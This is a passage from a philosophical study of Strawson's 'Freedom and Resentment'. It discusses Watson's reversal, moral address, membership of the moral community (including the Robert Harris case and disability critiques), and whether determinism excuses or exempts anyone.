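Gary Watson gave the best-known statement of the reversal in a 1987 essay on responsibility and the limits of evil. In that essay, translated into French as *La responsabilité et les limites du mal* (Watson 2012), he argues that Strawson's rivals, consequentialists and libertarians, share an assumption. Both think that reactive attitudes commit people to a proposition that they could understand without reference to those attitudes, and that this proposition gives the content of the belief that someone is responsible. Consequentialists (Strawson's optimists) think the proposition is about the effects of blame, while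 libertarians think it is about metaphysical freedom.

Watson takes Strawson to deny that there is any notion of responsibility independent of our practice of holding one another responsible. On this reading, we have to understand the idea that we are responsible through the practice, rather than explain the practice by saying that people are responsible. The practice consists less in accepting propositions than in expressing concerns and demands about how people treat each other. To regard someone as responsible is just to be ready to respond to him in these ways under certain conditions.

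The reactive attitudes still have standards of their own, which people can fail to meet. Watson explains this by distinguishing causes that inhibit resentment from reasons that do. Someone whom a stranger jostles in a crowd may feel no resentment because he is tired, busy, frightened or hardened to city life. These causes don't show that resentment would have been inappropriate. But if he notices that somebody else pushed the stranger into him, he has a reason not to resent the stranger, because the apparent disregard was not real.

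Watson also explains why Strawson thinks blame is more than a judgement about somebody's faults. If blame were only that, people who blame would be like clerks who keep a moral register for some unstated purpose. Ruth could record that Tom acted enviously while remaining detached from him. On what Watson calls the expressive theory of responsibility, she would have recorded what resentment responds to, but holding Tom responsible would also involve that response.

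However, Watson thinks the exemptions raise a difficulty for this theory. If resentment responded only to ill will, it should be in place whenever ill will is present. But a child can be spiteful, a man with psychosis can be hostile, and someone under great strain can be rude. In cases like the jostling, an excuse shows that there was no ill will to resent, whereas an exemption often explains where the ill will came from. The theory therefore needs an account of why some explanations inhibit resentment and others do not. Among Strawson's rivals, libertarians can say that the explanations that exempt are the deterministic ones, and consequentialists can say that they pick out people whom blame does not influence.

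If either answer were right, the usual order of explanation would return, because an independent fact about freedom or effects would explain who is responsible. Watson therefore looks for an answer within Strawson's own account. He proposes that we exempt some agents because it makes no sense, or less sense, to make the moral demand for regard on them. A defender of the reversal must then admit that facts about the agent determine whether the demand makes sense, but can still say that these facts matter because of their bearing on the demand.

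In a 2014 essay that Beglin discusses, Watson returned to the question and attributed to Strawson what he calls the "normative framework argument". The argument starts from people's basic concerns as social creatures, especially their concern for how others regard them. People do not adopt these concerns for a further reason, but the concerns give them reasons and together form a standpoint from which some considerations count and others do not. From this standpoint, it matters that Tom was told the folder was a duplicate, because this bears on whether he disregarded Ruth. Within this framework, people can criticise particular reactions and even whole customs of blame. But an optimist or pessimist who asks for a justification of the framework from outside is no longer asking about responsibility in the sense the framework gives it.

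Beglin develops this argument with the example of a restaurant kitchen whose cooks organise their work around getting food to customers efficiently. This concern explains why they work as they do and provides a standard for criticising them. If they keep the plates at the far end of the building, they are doing badly by a standard that is already part of their practice. Responsibility is similar, except that the kitchen's concern depends on other concerns, such as making a profit, and the cooks could have reason to drop it if circumstances changed. Strawson thinks the concern for other people's regard is basic. He compares it to the human commitment to induction, which means forming beliefs by expecting what people have not yet observed to resemble what they have. People can refine their inductive methods, but they did not choose induction and could not give it up.

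The later formulation makes it clearer how the practice can come first in the explanation and still be open to criticism. In 1987, Watson mainly stressed that responses constitute the practice. The 2014 argument rests on the concerns that those responses express, so it offers a standard by which a whole community's habits of blame could be judged mistaken. Beglin concludes that what it means to be responsible depends on why people hold each other responsible, not merely on what they do. He adds that the two are not wholly separable, because part of caring about others' regard is being disposed to react when it is missing.

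### Meaning and use

Other readers think that even this misstates what Strawson put first. In *Being and Holding Responsible*, De Mesel reads the same line about recovering "all we mean" as a remark about meaning. He argues that Strawson, like Wittgenstein, thought the meaning of a word consists in the rules for using it. These rules develop out of regularities in what people say and do. "The bishop moves diagonally" can describe how chess players usually move a piece, but it can also state a rule by which they teach the game and correct mistakes. Similarly, "circles are plane figures" states a rule for what to call a circle, not something people discovered by observation.

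De Mesel applies this to responsibility. People tend not to resent someone if they believe he did not know what he was doing. This regularity has hardened into a rule that people are not to hold such a person responsible. Other things being equal, it is appropriate to hold someone responsible if and only if he is responsible. So it is also a rule that the word "responsible" does not apply to someone who did not know what he was doing. If people had a rule that exempted everyone with red hair instead, they would have a different concept.

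The phrase "other things being equal" allows for cases where a person is responsible but a particular critic should not blame him. Tom is responsible for what he has done to Ruth's files, but she may be in no position to complain if she deleted his last year and laughed about it.

On this reading, being responsible and holding responsible depend on each other in different ways. Being responsible has its origin in the practice of holding people responsible, since without that practice there would be no rules for the word "responsible". De Mesel calls this dependence genealogical. Holding someone responsible, in turn, is justified by their being responsible. If someone asks Ruth why she blames Tom, she can properly answer that he is responsible, and support this by saying that he knew what was in the folder and deleted it out of envy. She doesn't need to mention what people in general tend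 to resent. The rule for "responsible" grew out of that tendency but doesn't refer to it, just as the rule for "circle" doesn't refer to how English speakers talk.

This weakens the reversal considerably. Practice is still prior to the concept, but individual judgements follow the usual order. In a study of Strawson's later work, De Mesel similarly argues that the concern for quality of will, which the reactive attitudes express, explains why people have the concept of responsibility but need not be among the conditions for applying it.

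Strawson's other writings on method make this reading more credible. Heyndels (2019), in *Strawson's Method in 'Freedom and Resentment'*, shows that Strawson thought philosophers should describe human concepts, explain how they arise from human nature and the world, and imagine how they might have been different. He preferred to describe a concept by tracing its connections with other concepts rather than by breaking it down into simpler parts. Defining responsibility as whatever makes resentment appropriate would fit poorly with this preference. It would also be odd for Strawson to treat resentment as the simpler notion, since he thinks resentment involves beliefs about what someone has done and why.

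But the idea that use fixes meaning applies to circles as much as to responsibility, so it can't be all there is to Strawson's reversal. De Mesel recognises this, and says that the account of meaning needs a second, naturalistic part, which explains why people have this practice at all. He criticises Watson, Beglin and Hieronymi for leaving out the part about concepts, not for being wrong about human nature. He also thinks that the concern for other people's regard makes the actual rules intelligible but not inevitable, since people with the same concern might have developed different rules, and so a different concept.

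Strawson's view seems distinctive because of its naturalism. Chess players could agree to change how the bishop moves and would then have a different game, but people could not stop caring whether a colleague deleted their work by mistake or out of contempt just by agreeing to. If they did stop caring, they could still record who had deleted what and train each other to be more careful, but the difference between Tom's envy and his honest mistake would matter to them only for predicting what he might delete next.

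## What it is to be a member of the moral community

Strawson's reversal puts the demand for regard first, so it matters who is subject to that demand. Strawson links being subject to it with being a member of the moral community, a phrase he uses only a few times and never defines. He first uses it when he writes that, to the extent that others see an agent as deluded or as lacking a moral sense, they do not see that agent as a "morally responsible agent", a "term of moral relationships" or a "member of the moral community". The terms of a relation are the things it connects, so a term of moral relationships is somebody who can be a party to them.

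It isn't clear whether these three phrases describe the same status. If they do, someone's membership of the community can't explain why he is a responsible agent, because calling him a member just repeats that he is one. If they don't, we need to say what membership is before asking whether it is enough for responsibility. Since the sentence is only about how others see the agent, they can be wrong about who is a member, as villagers are if they take a deaf man for simple-minded and stop expecting anything of him.

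### Making the demand, being subject to it and being protected by it

An ordinary adult makes a demand for regard, is subject to it and is protected by it. On a crowded train, for example, she demands that the other passengers show her some regard, they demand the same of her, and a bystander who saw somebody shove her would be indignant on her behalf. Strawson includes all three roles when he describes the demands that people make on others for themselves, on others for third parties and on themselves for others. Some people have only one or two of these roles.

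Suppose a nurse pinches a baby because it won't stop crying. Anyone who hears of it will be indignant, so the demand protects the baby. But if the baby scratches the nurse's face, she has no complaint against it. The baby isn't subject to the demand and doesn't make it either. It cries when somebody hurts it, but it cannot resent anyone, because resentment involves a belief about the other person's attitude.

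Severe dementia can have a similar effect on someone who used to have all three roles. If a man empties his mother's bank account because she will never notice, other people can be indignant on her behalf. If she mistakes her carer for a burglar and hits him, he has no reason to resent it. But she may resent him and accuse him of stealing her purse. She still makes some form of the demand on others after they have stopped making it on her. Mr Spock might be the opposite case, if he can understand and meet other people's demands but never resents anyone who ignores his own.

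When Strawson says that people now extend the demand to all men, he means that it protects everyone. His exemptions imply that not everyone is subject to it. Victoria McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, likewise notes that exempted people remain within the scope of moral regard. So do people who have done wrong. Strawson thinks indignation at a person weakens the general demand that he be spared suffering, but doesn't cancel it. Someone may want a burglar to go to prison and still be indignant if the guards beat him.

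Philosophers sometimes use "moral community" to mean everyone whom morality protects, including babies. Strawson uses the phrase more narrowly, for those who are subject to the demand and to whom others can address it. The baby is not yet a member in this sense, and the woman with dementia may no longer be one, but that makes it no less wrong to pinch the baby or rob the woman.

### Moral address

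Watson explains who is subject to the demand by asking whom we can sensibly address it to. People often keep their resentment to themselves, but Watson thinks the most direct way to express it is to complain to the person who caused the injury and demand better treatment. Such a complaint makes sense only if that person can understand it.

Children come to understand it gradually. As Watson describes them, very young children have no clear idea of the reality of other people and may not see how their behaviour affects others. Later they know what it is to hurt someone physically, but not what it is to hurt someone's feelings or the many subtle ways of doing so. Even when they have more or less grasped that, they may lack the idea of reasonable regard or of a justification. A four-year-old can know that pulling his sister's hair hurts her and still be baffled that she minds being left out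 of a game. He can understand her complaint about her hair, but he would largely fail to understand one about the game.

That complaint might still do some good, since an angry word may well make him include her next time. Watson stresses that blaming children often has useful effects, so a lack of such effects can't be why they are exempt. The complaint fails because the child can't yet understand the demand behind it. Understanding a demand also differs from complying with it. Most young children do much of what others ask without fully seeing why, and an adult can flout the demand only if he understands it.

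Watson adds that the conduct must reflect the person's moral self, and he uses this condition to explain why people make allowances for stress. A woman has less reason to complain about a man's angry remark if, once calm, he would reject it as firmly as she does. Watson admits that this raises a puzzle, because one could equally say that the remark reflects the man's moral self under stress. Whatever the answer, the condition concerns whether one outburst is really the man's, and it would be odd to say that he stopped being a member of the moral community while he was angry.

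In *Moral Address, Moral Responsibility, and the Boundaries of the Moral Community* (2007), David Shoemaker argues that a member must be able to care about a complaint as well as understand it. The member must care through empathy, either with the person who makes the complaint or with the person he has hurt. Suppose a psychopath can explain accurately why his lie upset his sister, but he is unmoved by her distress. He treats her complaint as information about her, and it gives him no reason to stop lying. People who complain want the other person to mind, and Shoemaker's condition reflects this. But it also leaves fewer people subject to the demand, and it excludes some who have done terrible things.

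### The case of Robert Harris

Watson tests the idea of address on a real murderer, Robert Harris, and quotes at length from press reports about him. On 5 July 1978, in California, Harris, who was 25, and his 18-year-old brother Daniel wanted a car for a bank robbery. They found two 16-year-olds, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, eating lunch in a car outside a fast-food restaurant. Harris forced them at gunpoint to drive to a canyon and promised that nobody would hurt them. The boys offered to wait before reporting the car stolen, and Mayeski wished him luck. As they walked away, Harris shot them both dead. About 15 minutes later he ate one of their hamburgers, laughed at his brother for feeling sick, and said it would be fun to pose as policemen and tell the parents.

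Harris appalled even the other men on death row, some of whom planned a party for the day of his execution. Yet there is an argument that their indignation was out of place. Watson quotes Lawrence Stern's suggestion that when people disapprove of someone morally, they normally believe that he shares, or could come to share, the principles they are relying on. Blame would then be a kind of invitation to talk. Harris, however, told one of his sisters that he had had his chance and had chosen the road to hell, and that there was nothing more to say. If blame makes sense only towards someone who might accept the invitation, Harris escapes blame because he is so far from accepting it.

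Watson rejects this conclusion because Harris, unlike a small child, understands the demand and means something by rejecting it. His refusal to discuss what he did makes people more indignant. Watson concludes that neither fellow membership of the moral community nor a real prospect of dialogue can be a condition for addressing a moral demand to someone, because otherwise being evil would exempt a person from such demands.

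Watson's view need not cut the link between responsibility and membership, because "member" can mean someone who is subject to the community's demands rather than someone who shares its aims. A man who denies that the state has any authority over him is hardly a loyal citizen, but he still owes his taxes. Harris has renounced the moral community in much the same way, and he is still subject to the demand he despises. Watson also allows for members who are not quite in good standing. The worry about extreme evil that Robert H. Wallace takes up is much weaker if membership requires only being subject to the demand and able to understand it.

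Shoemaker's condition is harder for Harris to meet, since a man who laughs about a killing may be incapable of empathy. But he evidently once had that capacity, because his sister Barbara remembered him as the most sensitive of nine children, who cried and cried when Bambi's mother died in the film. It is hard to tell whether he had lost it by the time he was 25 or had turned against it. Watson favours the second view and treats his cruelty as revenge on a moral order that had rejected him.

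His childhood gives some support to that reading. He was born prematurely, hours after his father kicked his mother in a jealous rage. She came to hate him and pushed him away when he tried to touch her. At 14 he went to a federal youth detention centre, where, according to his sister, he was repeatedly raped. Later he tortured cats and dogs for amusement.

People who learn this tend to feel differently about Harris, and it isn't obvious why. Watson points out that the murders were already ample evidence that Harris was incapable of ordinary relationships, and they softened nobody, so further evidence of this from his history wouldn't explain the change. He thinks the history makes people ambivalent, because they cannot combine sympathy for the boy Harris was and loathing for the man he became into one coherent response. They may also wonder whether they would have turned out any better in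 his place, and so feel less entitled to look down on him. These thoughts bear on the spirit in which other people blame Harris, and perhaps on whether they are in a position to blame him, but they don't imply that he owed nothing to the two boys he murdered.

*Moral Responsibility and Evil* approaches the paradox through Watson's 1996 distinction between answerability and attributability. Answerability is being responsible to someone, while attributability concerns whether an act is the agent's own in a way that reflects on him. So one could say that the murders reflect on Harris even if nobody can get an answer out of him. That seems right, but it may concede too much, because the boys' parents have a complaint against him whether or not he is willing to listen. This suggests that he is also answerable to them.

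### Partial membership

Strawson apologises for working with "crude dichotomies", and a strict division between members and non-members of the moral community is too crude. He says of parents and young children that "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". Suppose a three-year-old bites his sister and his father tells him to say sorry. The boy apologises to get his toy back, and his father acts sterner than he feels, so both are rehearsing. At seven, the boy may apologise unprompted because he has seen his sister's face, and if he doesn't, his father may be truly disappointed in him. There is no exact age at which the rehearsals stop. Strawson says that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult.

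Children also learn to make the demand while they are becoming subject to it. A girl who protests that her mother promised to take her swimming has begun to understand what it would be to let her mother down. For a time, her membership may cover only some of her conduct. If she learns things in the order Watson describes, she could be answerable for kicking an old neighbour well before she is answerable for cheerfully asking him when he is going to die.

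The psychoanalyst's patient, whose treatment aims to make his purposes conscious, is a partial member for a different reason. If he keeps missing his appointments, the analyst asks himself what the patient is avoiding and does not take offence. But if the patient also keeps his wife waiting in restaurants, she may reasonably be annoyed. Part of the analyst's suspension of ordinary moral attitudes therefore comes from his job, and is little evidence of the patient's standing with anyone else. The rest comes from the patient's condition. If his lateness makes sense only as the acting out of an unconscious purpose, his wife also has some reason to hold back her annoyance. Strawson's term "half-suspension" fits this mixture well.

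Partial membership is a problem for accounts that explain responsibility entirely by the reactions it makes appropriate. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, considers the argument that reactive attitudes may be too coarse to reflect small differences between agents. Two brothers of ten and eleven may differ slightly in how well they understand other people's feelings, and so in how responsible they are for the same cruel joke, while the cousin they made fun of resents them equally. One possible answer is that appropriate resentment can vary more finely than the resentment anyone feels. Another is to consider other reactions as well, since the cousin's parents may expect a fuller apology from the older boy. Watson's account has less difficulty here, because moral understanding itself comes in degrees.

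### How treating people as responsible helps to make them so

Strawson describes how children grow into the moral community but says little about what other people's reactions contribute to this. McGeer thinks they contribute a great deal. Reactive attitudes are responses to what someone has done, but on her view we also use them to seek a response from that person, and they tend to last until we get a suitable one.

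Suppose fifteen-year-old Maya borrows her brother's bicycle and leaves it unlocked, and someone steals it. Her brother is furious. His anger condemns what she did, but it also conveys that he expected better of her and thinks her capable of it. She retorts that he never locks it either. McGeer would count this defensive reply as a sign of moral competence, because Maya treats his anger as a charge she has to answer. They argue, and she learns that he saved for a year to buy the bicycle. She apologises and offers to pay him back, and eventually he forgives her. McGeer says forgiveness makes sense only at the end of an exchange like this, and it reaffirms that the wrongdoer can be trusted to do better.

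McGeer calls the ability to take part in such exchanges "co-reactivity" and regards it as the basic feature of a responsible agent. Each exchange also develops that ability, so she describes reactive attitudes as "scaffolding" for it. Maya now understands better what carelessness can do to someone, partly because her brother treated her as if she should already have known.

On this account, the optimists were right to think that holding people responsible serves a useful purpose. McGeer argues that their mistake was to suppose that people could achieve it by treating each other as objects of policy. She compares the practice to friendship. Friendships make the world better, but someone who helps a friend move house only because this increases the general happiness isn't thinking like a friend. Similarly, holding people responsible serves to regulate conduct by developing moral capacities,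 but the brother's anger at Maya is justified by her ability to understand and respond to it. If he were only pretending to be angry in order to train her, he would be treating her as an object of policy.

The account explains why people often treat teenagers as slightly more responsible than they are, and why this can be a kindness. Treating people as responsible helps them become so through practice, which takes time and doesn't work on everyone. It works only if they already have some moral understanding to develop. A parent who resents a newborn for crying does not help it develop any.

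McGeer applies the same idea to Harris. She thinks his refusal to live by moral demands does not amount to an obvious incapacity, though his childhood raises the question of how far his moral capacities ever developed. She takes this as a reason to hold him responsible, because doing so may develop capacities that are still rudimentary, but she allows that it may also call for a partial retreat to the objective attitude. McGeer separates the purpose of the practice from the reason for a particular reaction, so she need not say that the parents of the murdered boys resented Harris for the sake of his moral education, which is hard to believe. But if he had no prospect of changing, their resentment would be justified by the reason for it, his ability to understand what he did, and the purpose would add very little to that justification.

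### Whether responsibility needs a community at all

Maya needed her brother in order to learn something about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that nobody could be responsible alone. In 2016 Michael Zimmerman examined the slogan that there can be no moral responsibility without a moral community. He took it to mean that it is conceptually impossible for anyone to be blameworthy or praiseworthy unless there is a group of people who owe each other duties and hold each other responsible for neglecting those duties. He found no good reason to accept this.

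One of his targets is a definition he attributes to Strawson and many of Strawson's followers. On this definition, a person is responsible for something if and only if there is someone else for whom it is appropriate to adopt a reactive attitude towards that person because of it. So the last man alive could not be to blame for anything, even if he had poisoned everyone else, because nobody would be left to resent him.

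De Mesel replies on Strawson's behalf that the definition should be conditional. Someone is responsible for an act if it *would* be appropriate for another person who met certain conditions to adopt such an attitude. If anyone else had survived, that person could rightly have been indignant, so the last man is to blame.

Zimmerman objects that this still fails when no person is the victim. If a man torments a wild dog, no one else can resent it, because he has not mistreated anyone else. And if indignation is resentment on another's behalf, it seems no one can be indignant either. De Mesel answers that people do feel guilty about how they have treated animals, and that Strawson's descriptions of guilt and indignation need widening to include attitudes towards animals and things. That departs from what the lecture says, but it seems an improvement, since the moral demand can protect a dog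 that is unable to resent anything.

De Mesel also asks what it means to be without a community. A castaway whose friends are at home is obviously still responsible, and so is a sole survivor. In Michael McKenna's phrase, Robinson Crusoe carries his old moral community in his head, and when he feels guilty he takes the part of the other people himself. This helps with Watson's puzzle about moral address, which is how anyone can address a demand to himself.

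The hardest case is a person who has never had any company. De Mesel doubts that such a person could develop the capacities that responsibility requires, but he grants for the sake of argument that she could. He compares her to Alice, the only person who has ever existed, who sets up a chessboard and makes an opening move. We can say that Alice is playing chess, but only because we know what it is for two people to play. Similarly, a question may go unanswered, but nobody could understand what a question is without the idea of an answer.

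Zimmerman and De Mesel disagree less than it seems. Strawson was asking what is possible for human beings as they are, and Zimmerman is inclined to accept that such beings could not be responsible without a community. De Mesel does not claim that anyone must be around to hold a person responsible. Membership therefore requires abilities that people in fact acquire from each other, but it doesn't require other people to be present at the time. Even so, one can explain what it is to be answerable only by imagining someone who might ask for an answer.

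### Who decides who is left out

In practice, whether someone counts as a member depends a good deal on other people. In *The distortions of oppressive praise*, Jules Holroyd (2024) argues that this is a problem for theories that take the conditions of responsibility from existing practice, because oppressive norms shape that practice. Her examples show how prejudice against disabled people and fat people can distort praise. A stranger who congratulates a wheelchair user on buying his own groceries may mean well, but the praise reflects the stranger's low expectations of him.

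Other critics extend the point from praise to membership. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), a talk by the editor of the journal issue that included Holroyd's paper, challenges the assumption that only beings with the capacities of a typical human adult are responsible, an assumption that Stephanie Jenkins calls the capacities criterion. August Gorman objects to the pity with which Strawson writes about people whose minds differ from the norm, and Shelley Tremain argues that he marks out the moral domain by excluding disabled people from it. According to the talk, employers, prisons and hospitals push disabled people out of their communities, and Strawson then presents this exclusion as a natural fact about them. The talk also reports Holroyd's discussion of McGeer's 2019 comparison between being responsible and being fashionable. If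 the norms of fashion settle what is fashionable, outsiders have little ground to say that the fashion world is wrong. By the same reasoning, people whom the practice of responsibility leaves out would have little ground for complaint.

At least one of Strawson's remarks deserves this criticism. He says that in the extreme case of someone deranged, the only civilised attitude is to view that person "simply as something to be understood and controlled". But people can still be indignant on behalf of a woman with severe delusions, for instance if a hospital ties her to a bed to save on staff. Strawson should have said this, since his own account of the demand allows him to.

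Strawson's account of exemptions is less vulnerable. He admits that his descriptions probably reflect "local and temporary features of our own culture", but he exempts people because they lack a capacity, and a belief that someone lacks a capacity can be false even if everybody shares it. If an autistic woman cares a great deal about other people, but her colleagues take her flat voice as a sign that she doesn't, they are wrong by their own standard. McGeer similarly expects the accepted grounds of exemption to change as people learn more about psychiatric conditions.

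The critics can still ask who will notice such a mistake if nobody listens to the people who suffer from it. The idea of address helps here because address works in both directions. When a disabled man tells a doctor, "Talk to me, not to my carer", he is making a moral complaint, and the doctor can reply and see whether he follows the reply. The woman with dementia complained too, but she could not understand an answer. The editor of the journal issue asks why philosophers speculate about disabled people's agency when they could ask them about it, and a Strawsonian has good reason to agree.

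Some of the talk's other arguments don't distinguish being protected by the demand from being subject to it. The speaker suggests that denying that children are moral agents is at odds with campaigning for their rights. But the baby has a right not to be pinched by the nurse, and it owes her nothing in return. Eva Feder Kittay, whom the talk also cites, bases moral personhood on dependence and emotional ties rather than self-sufficiency. This is a good reason to think that the demand protects everyone, but it doesn't follow that everyone is subject to it.

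Disagreement between cultures is harder to deal with. The talk describes Indigenous traditions in which people and salmon have responsibilities to each other: the community looks after the salmon's habitat, and the salmon provide food in return. Someone who follows Watson will say the community may be answerable for the state of the river, but the salmon cannot be, because they could not understand a complaint. This relies on the test of address, which is part of what the two sides disagree about, and appealing to one culture's practice to settle the matter would beg the question. The same difficulty would arise over any unfamiliar candidate for membership, such as a machine.

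*Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2025) describes critics who doubt that responsibility is an individual capacity and see it as relational or structural. McGeer's view partly accommodates theirs. Suppose the staff of a residential home lock the cupboard when a young man with an intellectual disability takes other residents' food, but never complain to him. He has fewer chances to learn why the others mind, and after a few years his failure to understand seems to justify the lock. If the staff had told him that he had upset people and asked him to put it right, he might have become able to answer for what he did.

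But they could also make the opposite mistake. If he takes the food out of compulsion and they see it as spite, they will blame and perhaps punish him for something he could not help. The same critics have reason to worry about this mistake too, since they object that disabled people are far more likely than others to end up in prison.

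## Why being determined is neither an excuse nor an exemption

Suppose Tom deleted Ruth's files out of envy, in his right mind and knowing what was in the folder. He has neither an excuse nor an exemption, so on Strawson's account he is to blame. But if determinism is true, earlier causes made it inevitable that he would feel envious and press the key. If that counted as a plea, anyone could use it for anything they had ever done. If it were an excuse, no member of the moral community would ever be to blame, and if it were an exemption, the community would have no members. Either way, the reversal would lead to the pessimist's conclusion, so Strawson needs to show that determinism neither excuses nor exempts anyone.

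Strawson tries to do this without knowing exactly what determinism is. He assumes only that if the thesis is true, all behaviour is in some sense determined. He then asks whether accepting determinism would lead people to give up the reactive attitudes, and whether it should. These questions can have different answers, because people might go on feeling resentment even if they ought to give it up.

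### Causes and pleas

Strawson says nobody has ever claimed determinism implies that everyone who injures someone either doesn't know he is doing so or has a good enough reason. If people hurt each other only in these ways, it would be because of "the reign of universal goodwill", which determinism doesn't imply. If determinism is true, Tom's envy has causes, but he was still envious and still knew what he was deleting.

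"He couldn't help it" is a harder case. De Mesel reports John Martin Fischer's objection that this plea seems to work because the agent was not free to do otherwise, and perhaps nobody ever is if determinism is true. Fischer's own solution is that responsibility doesn't require this freedom, only that the agent acts from a mechanism that is his own and responds to reasons. Tom could meet this condition in a deterministic world if, for example, he would have left the folder alone had he known the hospital would sack him.

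Strawson kept the freedom to do otherwise. In later work that De Mesel quotes, he says that "He could have helped them" means only that certain kinds of obstacle, such as a lack of strength or money, were absent. If someone replies that it wasn't in the man's nature to help, people tend to condemn the man more. Similarly, Ruth is unlikely to forgive Tom if she hears that such an envious man was bound to delete her files.

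As for exemptions, Strawson says determinism does not imply that everybody lives in a world of delusion or that nobody has a moral sense. He also claims that when people take the objective attitude towards someone, it is never because they believe his behaviour was determined in a sense that might apply to all behaviour.

Strawson supports this with the cases of the growing child and the psychoanalyst's patient. A child gradually becomes answerable for her behaviour, but he says it would be grotesque to think that her behaviour gradually stops being determined, since an act either is determined or it isn't. And if the patient's lateness called for the objective attitude just because it was determined, his punctuality after successful treatment might call for it too, since that might also be determined.

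People sometimes cite a cause, such as a brain tumour, when they exempt someone. But a tumour exempts a man because it impairs his understanding or self-control. If it only changed his taste in food, it would be no defence for deleting a colleague's files. Strawson therefore seems right about how people use exemptions, though a pessimist can reply that people haven't fully considered what else their own standards imply.

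### Two senses of "abnormal"

When discussing resentment, Strawson also argues more briefly that determinism cannot exempt everyone. People take the objective attitude towards those who are excluded from ordinary adult relationships by deep-rooted abnormality or because they are children. But he says no consistent thesis can imply "that abnormality is the universal condition".

This argument seems to depend on an ambiguity in "abnormal". Not everyone can be abnormal in the sense of being rare, but rarity doesn't exempt anyone. Incapacity does exempt people, but everyone could be incapacitated without contradiction. Suppose a chemical in the water supply destroyed everybody's ability to understand that other people have feelings. Tom would then be normal compared with his neighbours, but he would not be answerable for what he did to Ruth. Russell had this possibility in mind when he objected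 that Strawson conflates abnormality with incapacity.

Strawson came to accept the possibility of universal incapacitation, if he had ever meant to deny it. *Minimal Optimism* (Emilsson 2024), a dissertation on Strawson's view of responsibility, prints a letter he wrote to Russell on 9 August 1992, in which he says he does not want to "rule out the idea of universal incapacitation as incoherent or logically impossible". He adds that a thoroughgoing pessimist must hold that determinism would have this consequence, which Strawson himself doesn't believe.

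That is a better argument than the one about abnormality. Tom can understand Ruth's complaint, and a man deep in delusion cannot. If determinism is true, it is true of both of them, so it doesn't remove this difference. The chemical in the water would remove it, but only by damaging Tom's understanding, which determinism doesn't do.

In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Hieronymi defends the original argument and treats it as central to Strawson's lecture. On her reading, as Emilsson sets it out, people exempt someone only if they see him as incapable of the relationships that are ordinary among human beings. She takes "ordinary" to mean "statistically ordinary". The pessimist wants to exempt everyone because of a fact that is true of everyone, so he must say that everyone falls outside what is ordinary, which is a contradiction.

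Hieronymi explains why the standard should depend on what is ordinary. A human society can exist only if its members generally meet certain demands, so the demands must be ones that most people can meet. For example, if people had much worse memories, a friend who forgot a lunch appointment would show no disregard, and people would expect friends to send reminders. A limitation that everyone shared would change what people demanded of each other, but it would not exempt them all.

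Emilsson doubts that Strawson meant this. Strawson repeats his reasoning about resentment when he turns to indignation, and often says so, but he leaves out the charge of self-contradiction. Emilsson doesn't find the charge in Strawson's later writings on responsibility either. That would be odd if it were his central argument. The letter to Russell is also hard to reconcile with Hieronymi's reading, on which nothing true of everyone could exempt anyone. Emilsson also notes that a statistical standard would rule out exemptions for anything true of most people, so if a disease left two thirds of adults with severe delusions, those delusions could no longer exempt them.

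Hieronymi could reply that such a disease would destroy the society whose demands these are. This seems plausible, but it concedes that a condition can spread so widely that too few people remain who can sensibly be held to those demands. Her idea is more convincing as an account of how demands adapt to ordinary human limits than as a guarantee that someone will always be able to meet them.

A fact that is true of everyone can still be relevant to blame. Villagers who blamed their neighbours for ruining the harvest by witchcraft were wrong in every case, because nobody can cast spells. That fact cleared all the accused by the villagers' own standards, since they were blamed for casting spells. Determinism would clear everyone in the same way if people ordinarily blamed others on the assumption that their choices have no sufficient causes. The dispute is about whether people do assume this,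 so it cannot be settled by pointing out that determinism applies to everyone.

### Giving up resentment altogether

Strawson admits that his dismissal of universal abnormality may seem "altogether too facile; and so, in a sense, it is". He thinks whatever it overlooks will come up in one remaining question, which is whether a belief in determinism could lead people to take the objective attitude towards everyone, all the time. People sometimes take this attitude even towards ordinary adults. Hieronymi treats this as a third kind of case in which ill will does not matter in the usual way, alongside unusual circumstances and lasting incapacity.

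Strawson finds no contradiction in the idea of permanent detachment from others, but he thinks it is "practically inconceivable" for human beings as they are. They are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships, and such detachment would leave them isolated. Ruth may hear a convincing lecture on determinism and still resent her sister for reading her diary the next day. Strawson finds it perhaps even harder to imagine people who resent injuries to themselves but feel no indignation on behalf of others, since they would all be close to moral solipsism.

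A pessimist can accept this and still ask whether it would be rational for people to give up the reactive attitudes if they could. Strawson replies that anyone who asks this has missed the point, because the commitment to these attitudes is part of the framework within which people justify particular reactions. He holds that this framework neither needs nor allows a justification from outside.

Strawson adds that if people did have a choice, it would be rational for them to base it on what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant to that. He says in a footnote that even if being more detached would make people more purely rational, it would not necessarily be rational to choose to become so. He also points out that pessimists have never explained why it would be rational to keep the reactive attitudes if determinism were false. It isn't obvious why Ruth's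 resentment would be more appropriate if Tom might equally well have left the files alone, with everything about him and his situation exactly the same.

Russell thinks these replies answer only one kind of pessimist. As De Mesel explains Russell's distinction, a "type-pessimist" thinks people need a justification for being prone to reactive attitudes at all, and have none if determinism is true. Strawson can reply that this proneness is natural and needs no justification. A "token-pessimist" accepts the proneness but thinks that each instance of resentment or gratitude would be unjustified if determinism were true.

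Human beings could not give up fear altogether, and it would be silly to ask them to justify being capable of it. But if nothing were ever dangerous, each particular fear would still be mistaken. Similarly, the token-pessimist claims that every particular case of resentment is unjustified by the framework's own standards, because those standards should take determinism into account. He isn't asking for a justification of the framework from outside, so to answer him Strawson has to rely on his own claim that determinism is neither an excuse nor an exemption by those standards.

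### What Strawson withdrew

The Indian philosopher Rajendra Prasad attacked Strawson's argument for this claim in an essay of 1995. According to De Mesel, Prasad quotes the passage about delusion and moral sense and finds in it an argument like this:

1. If one of the recognised excuses or exemptions applies, the reactive attitude is inappropriate.
2. Determinism does not imply that one of them always applies.
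3. Therefore determinism does not imply that reactive attitudes are always inappropriate.

Even if determinism doesn't make anyone ignorant, deluded or immature, it doesn't follow that resentment is still appropriate. Suppose someone argues that a mushroom is safe to eat because arsenic and cyanide kill people and it contains neither. The mushroom might contain some other poison. Likewise, determinism might by itself make resentment inappropriate.

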